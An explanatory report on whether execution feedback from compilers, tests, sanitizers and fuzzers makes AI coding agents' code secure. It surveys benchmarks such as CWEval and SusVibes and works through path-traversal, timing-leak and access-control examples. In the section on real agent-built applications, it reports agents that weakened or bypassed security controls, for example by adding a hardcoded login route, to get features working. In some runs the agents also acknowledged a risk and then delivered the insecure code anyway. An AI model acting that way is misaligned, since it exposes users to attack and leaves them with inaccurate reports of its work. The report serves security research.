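# Execution feedback and the security of code written by AI coding agents

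## What is execution feedback, and how is secure code measured?

An AI coding agent uses a large language model to write software and run it. Given a request such as "add a password-reset page", the agent reads the existing files, edits them, compiles or runs the result, reads the output and edits again. Execution feedback is whatever the agent learns from compiling or running the code, such as compiler errors, test results, crashes, logs and return values. This feedback helps the agent get code working, because compile errors and wrong answers usually show up as soon as the code is compiled or run. Security flaws are harder to detect by running the code. A program can do everything its users ask and still let a stranger read their files, and an ordinary run may give no sign of the problem. The main evidence on whether execution feedback makes an agent's code secure as well as working is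 a small set of controlled studies from 2025 and 2026.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the cycle runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model then produces either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as run a shell command. The software carries out any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final message for the user. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

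The surrounding software is usually called the harness. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for a competing agent, gives a request to fix failing tests as a typical example. The agent runs the test suite, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again.

The model's only information about the running program is the text that the harness adds to the prompt, so a flaw that produces no output adds nothing to that text. In an ordinary session, according to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the agent stops when the model judges that it has finished or needs more information. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these systems, argues that the decision to stop should be based on checks instead of the model's confidence, so that the loop ends when the required checks pass or when more attempts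 bring no improvement. That rule is sensible, but its value for security depends on what the checks cover. If they test only function, the loop ends when they pass, even if the code has a security flaw.

### Kinds of feedback

Feedback on the same event can vary in detail. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coarse compiler feedback, which indicates only success or failure, from detailed feedback, which includes the reason for an error and its location. Similarly, an agent may learn only that a test failed, or it may also get the expected value and a stack trace, the list of function calls in progress when the program broke.

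| Output | When it appears | What the agent can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler error | The code breaks the language's rules | The line and the reason, but nothing about behaviour |
| Test result | A test has run and checked the outcome | Whether the program behaved as expected on that input |
| Stack trace | An error stopped the program partway | The kind of error and the calls that led to it |
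| Sanitizer report | The program misused memory during a run | The kind of misuse and where it happened |
| Fuzzer crash | A generated input made the program fail | An input that reproduces the failure |

A sanitizer is checking code that the compiler adds to a program to halt it when it reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Without the sanitizer, the program might keep running and appear to work. A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs to find one that breaks it. Compiler errors, test results and stack traces appear during an agent's normal work, but somebody has to set up a sanitizer or fuzzer. Many harnesses also run a static analyser, which looks for flaws by reading code. Its warnings can enter the same loop, but they aren't execution feedback because the analyser doesn't run the code.

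The hope that execution feedback would improve security comes from its success in helping models write working code. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) had models revise their own programs after seeing test results, and measured whether the programs worked but not whether they were secure. GPT-4's score on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, rose from 72.8% to 80.6% with this feedback, and to at most 76.4% when the model debugged without running the tests.

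### Three uses of tests

A test can guide a model's repairs, grade the final code, or do both. In the MBPP experiment, each problem had three tests. Chen and colleagues put one in the prompt and ran it to guide the debugging, and kept the other two for the final grade. On TransCoder, a benchmark for translating C++ to Python, the model saw all ten tests for every problem. GPT-4's score there rose from 77.3% to 90.4%, a bigger gain than on MBPP, but the same tests were used to guide the repairs and grade them.

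*Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) separates these uses of tests experimentally. A test shown to the model before it writes any code becomes part of the specification and can change the first draft. A test run to guide repair can only change an existing draft, and only if that draft fails. If the code passes every test the agent can run, the results give the agent no reason to revise it, even if it has other faults. Tests held back for grading should not influence the code, so Liang and colleagues ran them once, on the finished program, and kept their inputs and results out of every prompt.

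In the studies that follow, visible tests are those whose results the agent gets, and hidden tests are those that only the graders run. Hidden tests add little if they repeat the visible ones, because code can pass by fitting the examples. For example, a visible test might request a path containing "../" from a file server to get outside the permitted folder. An agent could pass this test by writing code that deletes that exact sequence from requests, but a hidden test that encodes the same path would still reach the forbidden file. Liang and colleagues therefore divided their tests by type of behaviour or attack, with hidden cases that could vary the encoding, nesting, delimiters or boundary values.

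### Vulnerabilities, security tests and oracles

A vulnerability is a flaw in a particular program that an attacker can use to do something its owner never allowed. A weakness is the type of mistake behind a vulnerability. MITRE's *About CWE* defines it as a condition that "could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a public numbered list of weaknesses called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) reports that the current edition came out in October 2026 and has 956 weaknesses. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that a CWE number identifies a type of weakness, while a publicly known vulnerability in a specific product gets a separate CVE number. CWE-89, for instance, is the type called SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command.

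In a simple example of log injection (CWE-117), a developer asks for a function that writes each incoming message to a log with the time in front. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) studied 32 language models and found that nearly all of them produce code that writes the message to the log unchanged. An attacker can then send a message containing a line break, and the text after it looks like a separate, genuine log entry.

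A functional test checks whether a program does what somebody asked for. Here it might send "hello" and look for "hello" in the log, and the faulty function would pass. A security test attempts a misuse and passes only if the attempt fails. Here it would send the message with the line break and check that the log gained one entry, not two.

Functional and security tests both need an oracle, a rule that decides whether a result is right or wrong. A functional oracle often just compares the result with an expected value. A security oracle frequently has to check more than the return value, such as how long the program took, which memory it touched or whether it changed data it should have left alone. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang et al., 2026) points out that useful security feedback requires both an input that exposes the unsafe behaviour and a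 reliable way to judge the run, and that people often have neither for newly generated code.

### Four outcomes and three measures

Graders have to test the same program for both functionality and security, because a program that does nothing resists every attack. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) raises the case of a model that avoids vulnerabilities by producing such code. Milder versions are more likely in practice. A function that returns a constant, or leaves out the file operation the user wanted, may never reach the point where an attack could succeed. Running both kinds of test puts each program into one of four groups, depending on whether it passes or fails each kind.

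Take an invented agent that attempts 100 tasks:

| | Passes security tests | Fails security tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Works** | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| **Does not work** | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| **Total** | 54 | 46 | 100 |

The functional pass rate is the share of all tasks whose code works, which is 70% in this example. The joint pass rate is the share whose code both works and passes the security tests, which is 42%. Papers call the joint rate SecPass, sec_pass@1 or Func-Sec@1, among other names. Dividing the joint rate by the functional rate gives the secure share of working code, here 42/70, or 60%. Counting every program that passes the security tests would give 54%, but 12 of those programs don't work.

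Suppose the agent then runs its code against functional tests and repairs what fails, and 90 programs now work, 54 of them secure. The secure share of working programs is still 60%, so the feedback hasn't made working code any more likely to be secure. The joint pass rate has still risen from 42% to 54%, because more programs work, and the number of working programs with a vulnerability has risen from 28 to 36. The secure share is therefore the better measure of whether feedback makes code safer, but it isn't enough by itself, since an agent could raise it by failing at all the risky tasks.

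### How CWEval pairs the two kinds of test

Peng and colleagues apply this joint grading in their benchmark, CWEval, which several later studies of feedback also use. It has 119 tasks covering 31 CWE types in five languages (C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python). Each task asks for a single function and gives its inputs, outputs and a plain description of what it should do. The function always involves an operation with a security risk, but the description never mentions security, because Peng and colleagues assume that most users won't either.

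Every task comes with functional tests, security tests and at least two reference solutions. One solution passes every test, and another passes the functional tests but fails at least one security test. Together they show that code can work as required and still be insecure, and that a programmer can avoid the weakness without giving up any required behaviour. The security oracle depends on the weakness being tested. For code that an attacker could stall with a crafted input, the oracle is a time limit. For C code that might read outside its allotted memory, Peng and colleagues compile the program with AddressSanitizer and count any error it reports as a failure.

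They ran the code because static analysis did badly on tasks like these. In one task, the code redirects a visitor to an address the visitor supplies, and a careless solution checks only that the address contains the trusted site's name. CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, caught two faulty versions of this check, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a correct one.

CWEval scores are often written as func@k for working code and func-sec@k for code that is also secure, where k is the number of attempts the model gets. If a model writes n programs for a task and b of them pass both kinds of test, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen programs passes both is 1 − C(n − b, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. Func-sec@k is the average of this chance over all tasks. With k = 1 the formula reduces to b/n, the joint pass rate in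 the example above. Larger values of k give higher scores and measure whether the model can produce a secure solution at all. The k = 1 score is a closer match for an agent that hands over one finished program.

Testing function and security on the same tasks can reveal problems that separate tests miss. The developers of SafeCoder, a method for training existing models to write secure code, tested the two on separate sets of tasks, and the small model CodeLlama-7b seemed to become much more secure without working less well. On CWEval, Peng and colleagues found that the same training cut the model's functional pass rate from 30.8% to 15.4% and its joint pass rate from 13.8% to 7.4%. The share of working code that was also secure, calculated from those figures, rose slightly, from about 45% to 48%. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to avoid security-sensitive code, which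 would score well on separate benchmarks.

Some papers report the gap between the functional and joint rates instead of the secure share, but the gap can stay nearly the same while the secure share improves. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that the functional pass rate on CWEval rose from 69% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 94% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the gap barely changed, ending at 28 points. Because the joint rate rose by about as much as the functional rate, the secure share went from roughly 55% to 70%. The newer model still writes a lot of vulnerable code, but its working code is more likely to be secure.

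"Secure" in all of these scores means that the program resisted the particular attacks in the tests. Similarly, Santos de Moura and colleagues call code that passes its tests "functionally plausible" because a test suite can't prove a program correct. CWEval's tasks are single functions, which makes it easy to see what a model wrote and why it failed, but they are much smaller than most of what coding agents work on. Benchmarks such as SusVibes, with 186 tasks in Python repositories, are closer to daily work.

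## Which security flaws do compiling and running reveal?

Running a program reveals a security flaw only if the run triggers the flaw and the result differs visibly from what a safe program would produce. Some flaws meet both conditions with the right input. Others become visible only when a tester compares two runs or knows a rule that isn't in the code, and a few hardly affect the output.

| What a tester needs | Examples | What an ordinary run shows |
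|---|---|---|
| One run with the right input | Memory corruption, injection, path traversal | Usually nothing, because ordinary inputs don't trigger the flaw |
| Two runs to compare | Timing leaks, one user seeing another's data | Two normal-looking results |
| A rule about who may do what | Missing login or ownership checks | A successful request |
| A look at the source code or stored data | Predictable tokens, weak password storage | A token or login that works |

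### What compilers catch

A compiler checks code before it runs and rejects code that breaks the language's grammar or calls a function that doesn't exist. In many languages, it also rejects values of the wrong type. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi, 2026) measured how much this feedback helps. It gave 699 C programming tasks to 16 models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model first tried every task once without help. In a second test, the code was compiled with gcc and any error message was returned to the model, for up to five attempts. The share of programs that compiled rose for every model, by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points. Llama 3.3, the largest model, went from 92.0% to 99.9%.

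On the tasks where compiler access helped most, syntax errors fell by 75% and undefined references by 87%. An undefined reference is a call to a function that the compiler can't find, or a missing main function. These figures leave out the tasks where the compiler made little difference, so the drops across all 699 tasks were probably smaller. Kjellberg and colleagues attribute the large drops to error messages that identify the problem precisely. Errors with less helpful messages fell less, such as cases where the model wrote in the wrong language, which fell by 44%.

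The study did not measure security, and its manual check of whether the programs worked covered only three tasks. On those tasks, the number of incorrect programs across the 16 models fell from 26 to 14 out of 48, but fully correct ones rose only from 12 to 16. Many of the repaired programs compiled but did only part of the job. Most models also changed little between attempts beyond what the compiler had flagged, so a vulnerability on a line that compiled would probably have remained.

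How much a compiler catches depends on the language. A C compiler usually accepts a program that writes past the end of an array or uses memory after releasing it, though it may give a warning. The Rust compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory, and it rejects ordinary code that could use memory after releasing it or that lets two threads change the same data without coordination. Where it can't check an array position in advance, it adds a check that stops the program at run time if the position is out of bounds. An agent writing Rust therefore gets errors for many flaws that would produce none in C.

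Rust's guarantee doesn't cover blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer has to ensure that memory use is correct. The guarantee also applies only to memory, so a Rust function that pastes a visitor's text into a database command, or deletes an account without checking who is logged in, compiles without errors.

### Flaws that one run can show

A C program might copy a username into a 16-byte space without checking its length. A test with the name "alice" passes. A 20-character name overwrites whatever comes next in memory, but the program may still print the right greeting. AddressSanitizer, which CWEval uses for its C tasks, puts forbidden zones around each block of memory and checks reads and writes against them. When it is on, the long name stops the program, and AddressSanitizer reports the kind of error, the size of the write and the place in the code. This report is about as specific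 as a syntax error, so an agent can act on it in much the same way.

The sanitizer only checks code that runs, so someone still has to supply the long name. A fuzzer can often find one. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (Wienczkowski, 2026) describes how fuzzers refine their inputs using signals such as crashes and coverage (which parts of the code each input reached). This suits memory errors because a crash is a failure whatever the correct output was. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) notes that a sanitizer report with a crashing input is precise and repeatable, but exists only for failures that a sanitizer or crash check can observe. Injection and path traversal usually end in a normal response, so these checks usually miss them.

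Ordinary tests sometimes reveal an injection flaw. If a search page pastes the user's text into an SQL command, a search for "lamp" works, but a search for "O'Brien" may cause a database error because the apostrophe ends the text early. The error message describes a syntax problem, not a security problem, so an agent might just delete apostrophes from searches. A deliberate attack can be harder to notice, since it may return every row in the table with no error. To catch it, the test must compare the results with the rows the search should have returned.

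*When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) describes three programs that the model Kimi-2.6 wrote to reassemble fragmented network messages. All three passed the full public test suite, yet 22 of 25 conclusive attacks on them succeeded. The programs sorted and joined the fragments without checking for overlaps, although the model's notes on the protocol included the rule about overlaps. In another condition of the experiment, the same model wrote an explicit overlap check, and only 2 of 27 attacks succeeded. A single run with overlapping fragments was enough to expose the flaw, but the public tests didn't include one. They checked for correct reassembly and never required the program to refuse a bad message.

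### Comparing runs and knowing the rules

For other flaws, even the right input produces a result that looks normal by itself. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains why by distinguishing two kinds of requirement on traces, where a trace is the record of one execution. A trace property is a requirement that a tester can check on each trace separately, such as "the program never writes to the network after reading a file". A single bad trace is enough to disprove it. A hyperproperty is a requirement on the program's whole set of traces, so checking it can mean comparing several. If T is the set of all traces a program can produce, the program satisfies a trace property P when T ⊆ P, meaning that every trace is acceptable, and a hyperproperty H when T ∈ H, meaning that the set as a whole is one of the acceptable sets.

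Noninterference requires that the actions of users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users observe. Timing leaks break a similar requirement. Suppose a login page takes 80 milliseconds to reject a wrong password for a real account, but 5 milliseconds when the account doesn't exist, because it skips the password calculation. Both responses contain the correct error message, but an attacker who compares the times can work out which accounts exist. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), the paper that introduced SusVibes, includes a timing leak of this kind in Django, a Python web framework.

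For many such requirements, a fixed number of traces, k, is enough to prove a violation. Clarkson and Schneider show that a tester can then combine k copies of the program into one and check the hyperproperty as an ordinary trace property of the combined program. For the login page, k is two. A test would try a real and an invented username many times each, and fail if the average response times differ by more than chance would explain. The agent would then get an ordinary test failure, but only if somebody had thought to make the comparison.

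Similarly, a tester can create an invoice as Alice and request it as Bob to check whether one user can see another's data. The comparison isn't strictly necessary here. Clarkson and Schneider class access control as a trace property, because a single trace in which Bob opens Alice's invoice proves a violation if the tester has a table of who may do what. Without that table, the trace looks like normal use, since a user requested an invoice and received it. A second account helps in practice because the tester must then decide whether Bob should be allowed to see the invoice.

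Missing authorisation is hard to observe for the same reason. If nobody wrote a check on who may delete a record, there is no faulty line to crash, and every deletion succeeds. Functional tests rarely expose this because they normally run as a user who has permission. In *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026), the functional tests all use correct authorisation. Only the 26 separate security tests, six of them for access control, check that the program refuses anything. An agent can't learn from running the code which requests should fail, so somebody has to write those rules down or the agent has to infer them from the application's purpose.

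Agents often leave such checks out. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports an experiment by DryRun Security, a company that sells code-scanning tools. Three agents each built a family health app and an online game, and DryRun found 143 security issues in 30 batches of changes. All three agents produced broken access control in both applications, mostly sensitive or destructive operations that didn't require a login. In every codebase, the agent had also written code to limit repeated requests but never connected it to the application. An app with a disconnected limiter responds normally until somebody sends it too many requests. DryRun counted the issues with its own product, so the total deserves some caution, but a missing connection is easy to confirm by reading the code.

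### Flaws that ordinary output hides

A tester can miss weak randomness even when inspecting the output. A password-reset token from Python's general-purpose `random` module looks much like one from its `secrets` module, and the reset link works with either, so a test that requests one token and checks that it works would pass. But anyone who collects several hundred full outputs from the general-purpose generator can calculate the ones that follow. Infinum's *Security Gaps in Vibe-Coded Applications*, a software agency's account of testing three AI-generated applications, reports that AI-generated secret tokens often follow predictable patterns.

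Insecure password storage can also go unnoticed when a program runs, because a login succeeds whether the database holds the password itself, an outdated hash such as MD5, or a slow hash designed for passwords. A tester can expose the difference by reading the stored value, or by making the choice of algorithm part of the required behaviour so that a test can check it. Liang and colleagues give an example of the second approach, a task on weak cryptography in which the program had to reject MD5. The model's first version failed to do so, but after one revision it passed all the hidden functional and security tests. For a password database or token generator, searching the source code may be simpler.

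### A file server in four versions

Path traversal is one of the easier flaws to show in a single run, but an agent can repair it several times without fully closing it. Suppose a user asks for a function that returns files from the folder /srv/files, and the agent writes this:

```python
base = "/srv/files"
path = os.path.join(base, name)
return open(path, "rb").read()
```

The functional test requests "report.pdf", gets the right contents and passes, so the agent stops there. *Finding Vulnerabilities via LLM-Augmented Semantics-Aware Type-Checking* (2026) explains path traversal with nearly the same code, which is vulnerable because each "../" in a requested file name moves up one folder.

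Now suppose a tester adds a visible security test that requests "../secret.txt" and expects a refusal. It fails, and the output shows that the function returned the contents of /srv/secret.txt. The agent bans the two dots:

```python
if ".." in name:
    raise PermissionError
```

Every visible test now passes, but an attacker can request "/etc/passwd". Python's join function discards the first part of a path when the second part starts with a slash, so the result is /etc/passwd, which contains no dots. The ban also blocks a harmless file called "notes..txt", a functional fault that none of the tests covers.

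The tester adds a test for the absolute path. It fails, and the output shows the contents of /etc/passwd. The agent drops the ban and checks where the path really leads:

```python
path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(base, name))
if not path.startswith(base):
    raise PermissionError
```

The realpath function finds the final location by resolving any ".." and any symbolic links (files that point to another location). This is a better repair, and both attack tests pass. But startswith compares characters, not folder names. A request for "../files-private/salaries.csv" resolves to /srv/files-private/salaries.csv, which begins with "/srv/files", so the function returns the file. The earlier ban would have blocked that request. The original "../" test doesn't catch the problem because /srv/secret.txt doesn't begin with "/srv/files".

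Experienced programmers make this mistake too. In 2016, the maintainers of plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives, fixed a path traversal flaw with the same kind of prefix check. Paths to a sibling folder could still pass the check until the maintainers corrected the comparison in 2025. Iranmanesh and colleagues, who describe this case, traced 23 gaps that official security fixes had left open across 19 projects. Maintainers had later closed 14 of them, after a median of just over two years, and the other nine were still open.

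Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server* describes finding the prefix check in an Anthropic tool that gives AI models access to chosen folders. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw high severity. Asking a model to think harder may not catch the flaw either. *SecPI* (2026), a paper on training models to reason about security, prints one model's reasoning about a prefix check on a resolved path. The model decided that the check "ensures that the target is within the directory".

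In the file-server example, a third security test requests the salaries file and fails. The agent now compares whole folder names:

```python
if os.path.commonpath([base, path]) != base:
    raise PermissionError
```

The longest path that /srv/files and /srv/files-private/salaries.csv share is /srv, so the function rejects the request. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) shows the same fix for a file-reading flaw in Gradio, a Python library for building web demos.

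Even this version isn't safe in every setting. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) records a second flaw in the Anthropic tool, which let symbolic links inside a permitted folder lead to files outside it. The realpath call in the example follows existing links before the check, but an attacker who can create files in the folder might add a link between the check and the file opening. A test would have to add the link in that same interval to expose the flaw. Every failing test in this example led to a real improvement, but once the tests passed, their output didn't reveal the next possible attack.

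### Flaws in real agent-built applications

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) studied which flaws end up in working software. Vibe coding means describing an application in plain language and letting an agent write nearly all of the code. The researchers collected 9,041 such applications from GitHub, built with Claude Code or Lovable, and audited a random sample of 200 live web applications. AI auditors read the code and proposed possible flaws, which counted only if two of the researchers agreed they were exploitable. This process confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 91% of the audited applications had at least one.

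The table sorts these flaws by their category in OWASP's widely used list of web security risks. The last column applies the earlier distinctions only approximately, because each category contains several kinds of flaw.

| Category | Flaws | Share of all flaws | Applications affected | What a test would usually need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 339 | 28.6% | 64.0% | A rule about who may do what, often a second account |
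| Injection | 199 | 16.8% | 54.0% | A hostile input and a check on its effect |
| Authentication failures | 176 | 14.8% | 51.5% | An attempt to get in without valid credentials |
| Cryptographic failures | 112 | 9.4% | 36.5% | A look at the code, settings or stored data |
| Security misconfiguration | 108 | 9.1% | 36.5% | A check of the deployed settings |
| Five other categories | 252 | 21.2% | 6.0% to 28.5% each | Varies |

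Memory corruption isn't among the main categories of flaws. Over 96% of the collected applications are web applications, written mainly in JavaScript and TypeScript, which manage memory automatically. Sanitizers give some of the clearest security feedback, but they would detect little in such software.

Deng and colleagues' analysis of causes suggests that an ordinary test run would miss most of the flaws, though they didn't measure this. They traced 658 flaws, or 55.5%, to security requirements that the user's request didn't state, such as checking permissions on the server or cleaning input before using it. Omitting these often leaves the visible features unchanged. The proportion of flaws caught also depends on how thorough the tests are. In one application, the agent had left a note to add password checking later, and the login accepted any password for a known email address. A test with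 the correct password would pass, but a test with a wrong one, which many developers would include, would expose the flaw.

The study can't show how many flaws execution feedback had already removed, because it only includes those that survived development. Feedback seems to have removed some. Only 13 flaws came from invented technical details, such as functions that don't exist, and Deng and colleagues say that many such mistakes break the application and so get corrected during development. In one case that survived, the code called an encryption function that doesn't exist, but the surrounding error handling caught the failure, and the application went on storing secrets without effective encryption.

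Visible errors can also lead an agent to remove protection. Deng and colleagues attribute 100 flaws, or 8.4%, to fixes that got a feature working by weakening or bypassing a security control. In one application, the login service was producing an error, and the fix added a second login route with a hardcoded username and password. A normal run would not show that this route was dangerous.

Deng and colleagues then recreated the situations behind 70 of the flaws and gave agents each task three times under each of eight conditions. With a short, non-expert prompt, the agent reintroduced the flaw in 25.7% of runs. Adding that the code should be ready for production cut this to 11.0%. For flaws caused by unstated security requirements, the rate fell from 24.2% to 6.1%, even though the added wording didn't mention the particular flaw. Asking the agent to review its own changes left that rate at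 24.2%. So some of these omissions resulted from what the agent was trying to achieve rather than from a lack of knowledge. Across all conditions, the agent reintroduced the flaw in 434 runs, and in 90 of those it explicitly acknowledged the risk before delivering the insecure code.

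## How often is code that passes its tests still vulnerable?

Deng and colleagues found many flaws in finished applications, but their audit couldn't show which tests the code had passed during development. SusVibes measures this more directly by running every solution through a fixed set of functional tests and a separate set of security tests. In 2025, the agent that wrote the most working code failed the security tests on about 80% of its working solutions. A stronger agent in 2026 produced working code for almost every task, but about 70% of those solutions failed the security tests.

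### Building tasks from past mistakes

Each of the 186 tasks in the latest version of *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* starts from a vulnerability that programmers introduced into an open-source Python project and later fixed. The fix gives the researchers a vulnerable and a secure version of the code. The tests added with the fix become the security tests, and the project's older tests become the functional tests.

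An AI agent then takes the vulnerable version and deletes the whole feature containing the flaw. A second agent writes a request for the missing feature in the style of a GitHub issue, with instructions not to mention security or explain how to build the feature. A third checks each line of the secure version against the request. If the request doesn't justify everything in the secure version, the process starts again with a larger deletion. This is meant to produce a request that covers the secure behaviour without stating it explicitly.

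Finally, the researchers run the tests on three versions of the project. They keep a task only if the results match this pattern:

| Version of the project | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature deleted | Fail | Fail |
| Vulnerable feature | Pass | Fail |
| Fixed feature | Pass | Pass |

In the middle row, the vulnerable version passes the functional tests, so those tests can't detect the original flaw. An agent that repeats the original programmers' mistake can run every functional test and see no failures.

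The researchers began with about 20,000 records of fixed vulnerabilities. About 450 were in suitable Python projects and came with changes to the tests, and 200 of those passed the three checks. A later review of the security tests cut the total to 186 tasks, covering 79 CWE types in 100 repositories. The reference solutions change 175 lines on average. In the earlier 200-task version, a typical task had 69 functional tests but fewer than four security tests.

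SusVibes tasks are riskier than ordinary programming because each involves a feature where people made a security mistake that the existing tests missed. The failure rates therefore apply to features like these, not to agent-written code in general.

### What the agents could run and see

Each agent worked in a container with the project installed. It could run its code, read the output and revise for up to 200 steps before submitting one solution. The results were poor even though the standard prompt told agents to follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities.

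It is less clear whether the agents could run the functional tests used to grade them. One of the prompts in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* describes the tests as hidden, but that prompt was for the agent that wrote the feature requests. The instructions for deleting a feature forbid removing test files, which suggests that the project's old tests stayed in place. Compagna (2026), who describes rerunning the benchmark for the security company Endor Labs, writes in *Agent Security League* that agents see the functional tests but not the security tests. Le and colleagues, who also used SusVibes, told their attack-writing model not to read any test files in the repository, so it probably contained some.

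The agents could therefore almost certainly see the functional tests, or at least run them if they chose to. The security tests were hidden, so the agents had plenty of execution feedback, but none that would have helped with the original flaw.

### Results from 2025

The researchers tested four models in three harnesses: the open-source SWE-agent and OpenHands, and Anthropic's Claude Code. Each cell gives the functional pass rate, the joint pass rate and, in brackets, the share of working code that is secure, calculated from those two rates.

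| Model | SWE-agent | OpenHands | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% / 11.8% (21%) | 53.2% / 11.8% (22%) | 41.4% / 5.9% (14%) |
| Kimi K2 | 21.5% / 5.4% (25%) | 36.0% / 9.1% (25%) | 40.3% / 8.6% (21%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.3% / 6.5% (36%) | 19.9% / 8.1% (41%) | 12.9% / 3.8% (29%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1% / 12.9% (35%) | 50.5% / 10.8% (21%) | 34.9% / 6.5% (19%) |

SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working solutions for 106 of the 186 tasks, and 22 of those also passed the security tests. A user who accepted its code whenever the functional tests passed would have accepted 84 vulnerable features.

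Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest secure share, but it completed fewer than a fifth of the tasks, and those might have been the easy ones. It still came first when the comparison was limited to tasks that all four models had solved, with 30.4% of its solutions secure, against 18.3% to 22.0% for the others. A model that writes working code more often doesn't necessarily write safer code. Gemini 3 Pro, the successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed about twice as many tasks in SWE-agent, but on the shared tasks an average of only 21.4% of its solutions were secure.

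Solutions to larger tasks were less likely to work, and less likely to be both working and secure. When the reference solution changed a single file, 66.9% of the solutions from SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet worked, and 15.4% were both working and secure. On the 33 tasks that involved more than two files, ten of its solutions worked, and one of those was also secure.

### A password check that works and leaks

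The timing leak in Django comes from a task on `verify_password`, a function that compares a submitted password with the stored hash. Some accounts have no usable password, so the answer for them is always no, and the obvious code returns that answer at once. In simplified form:

```python
if password is None or not is_password_usable(encoded):
    return False
return hasher.verify(password, encoded)
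```

SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet wrote an early return like this one. It passed the functional tests because `False` is the correct result. But Django does a slow password calculation even when a username doesn't exist, so an unusually quick refusal reveals that the account is real. The secure version does a dummy calculation before returning `False`, so both refusals take about the same time. As with the earlier login example, the leak shows only when someone compares two requests.

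Other solutions had more obvious flaws. In aiohttp-session, a library that keeps users logged in, SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro stored the maximum age of a session and read its creation time but never compared the two, so a stolen login cookie would keep working long after it should have expired. In Wagtail, a content management system, OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet copied external link addresses straight into the page, so an address beginning with "javascript:" would run an attacker's script in the browser of anyone who clicked it. Normal sessions and links work despite these flaws.

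A single test with an old cookie or a hostile link would have exposed either flaw, and the agents were free to write one. *SecureVibe* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, offers a partial explanation for why agents often don't write such tests. Agents that wrote working but insecure code were less than half as likely as those that wrote secure code to plan and test for the hidden security requirements, and they tended to stop after the functional tests passed.

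### Telling the agent about the risk

The agents may not have known which kind of vulnerability to look for. SusVibes tested this with SWE-agent and Claude 4 Sonnet by adding more specific advice to the standard security reminder. In one condition, the prompt named the CWE type behind the original vulnerability. In another, the agent read a list of all the CWE types in the benchmark and chose the most relevant ones before coding.

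| Prompt | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Secure share |
|---|---|---|---|
| General security reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Agent chooses likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Prompt names the weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

Naming the weakness produced six more solutions that were both working and secure, but three fewer working solutions overall. That is a small gain for information that a real user would rarely have, and 75 of the 103 working solutions were still vulnerable. Some of the gain may also be due to chance. Compagna ran one agent ten times on the same 20 tasks and concluded that scores on this benchmark are uncertain by at least two or three percentage points. In the 200-task version of the experiment, the same kinds of hint had not raised the joint rate.

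When the agent chose the weaknesses itself, it listed about seven per task, although most tasks have only one, and it still often missed the relevant one. It identified 67% of the relevant types on tasks where its code was secure, and 56% on tasks where its code worked but was vulnerable. Identifying the relevant types seems to help, but the difference is too small to explain most of the failures.

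The extra advice also broke some solutions that had been working and secure. The researchers suspect that the agent concentrated on security and neglected ordinary requirements. A CWE label doesn't show which line is wrong or provide an attack to try, so the agent still has to work out a defence and a way to test it.

### Newer agents on the same tasks

In 2026, Le and colleagues ran newer models on the 186 tasks. The figures below are their baselines, without feedback from automated attacks. Adding that feedback raised the average joint rate by three to five points. OpenCode is another open-source harness.

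| Model | SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 54.3% / 17.7% (33%) | 93.0% / 28.5% (31%) | 59.1% / 14.5% (25%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.2% / 16.1% (42%) | 81.7% / 22.0% (27%) | 67.7% / 18.8% (28%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.1% / 25.3% (29%) | 91.9% / 19.4% (21%) | 66.7% / 17.7% (27%) |

A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, averaged 44.1% and 12.4% across the three harnesses.

OpenCode with GPT-5.4 had the highest rates of working solutions (93.01%) and of solutions that were both working and secure (28.49%). About 31% of its working solutions were secure, compared with 21% for the agent that wrote the most working code in 2025. Despite this improvement, somebody who relied on functional tests alone would accept 120 vulnerable solutions from the newer agent, up from 84, because it completed many more tasks.

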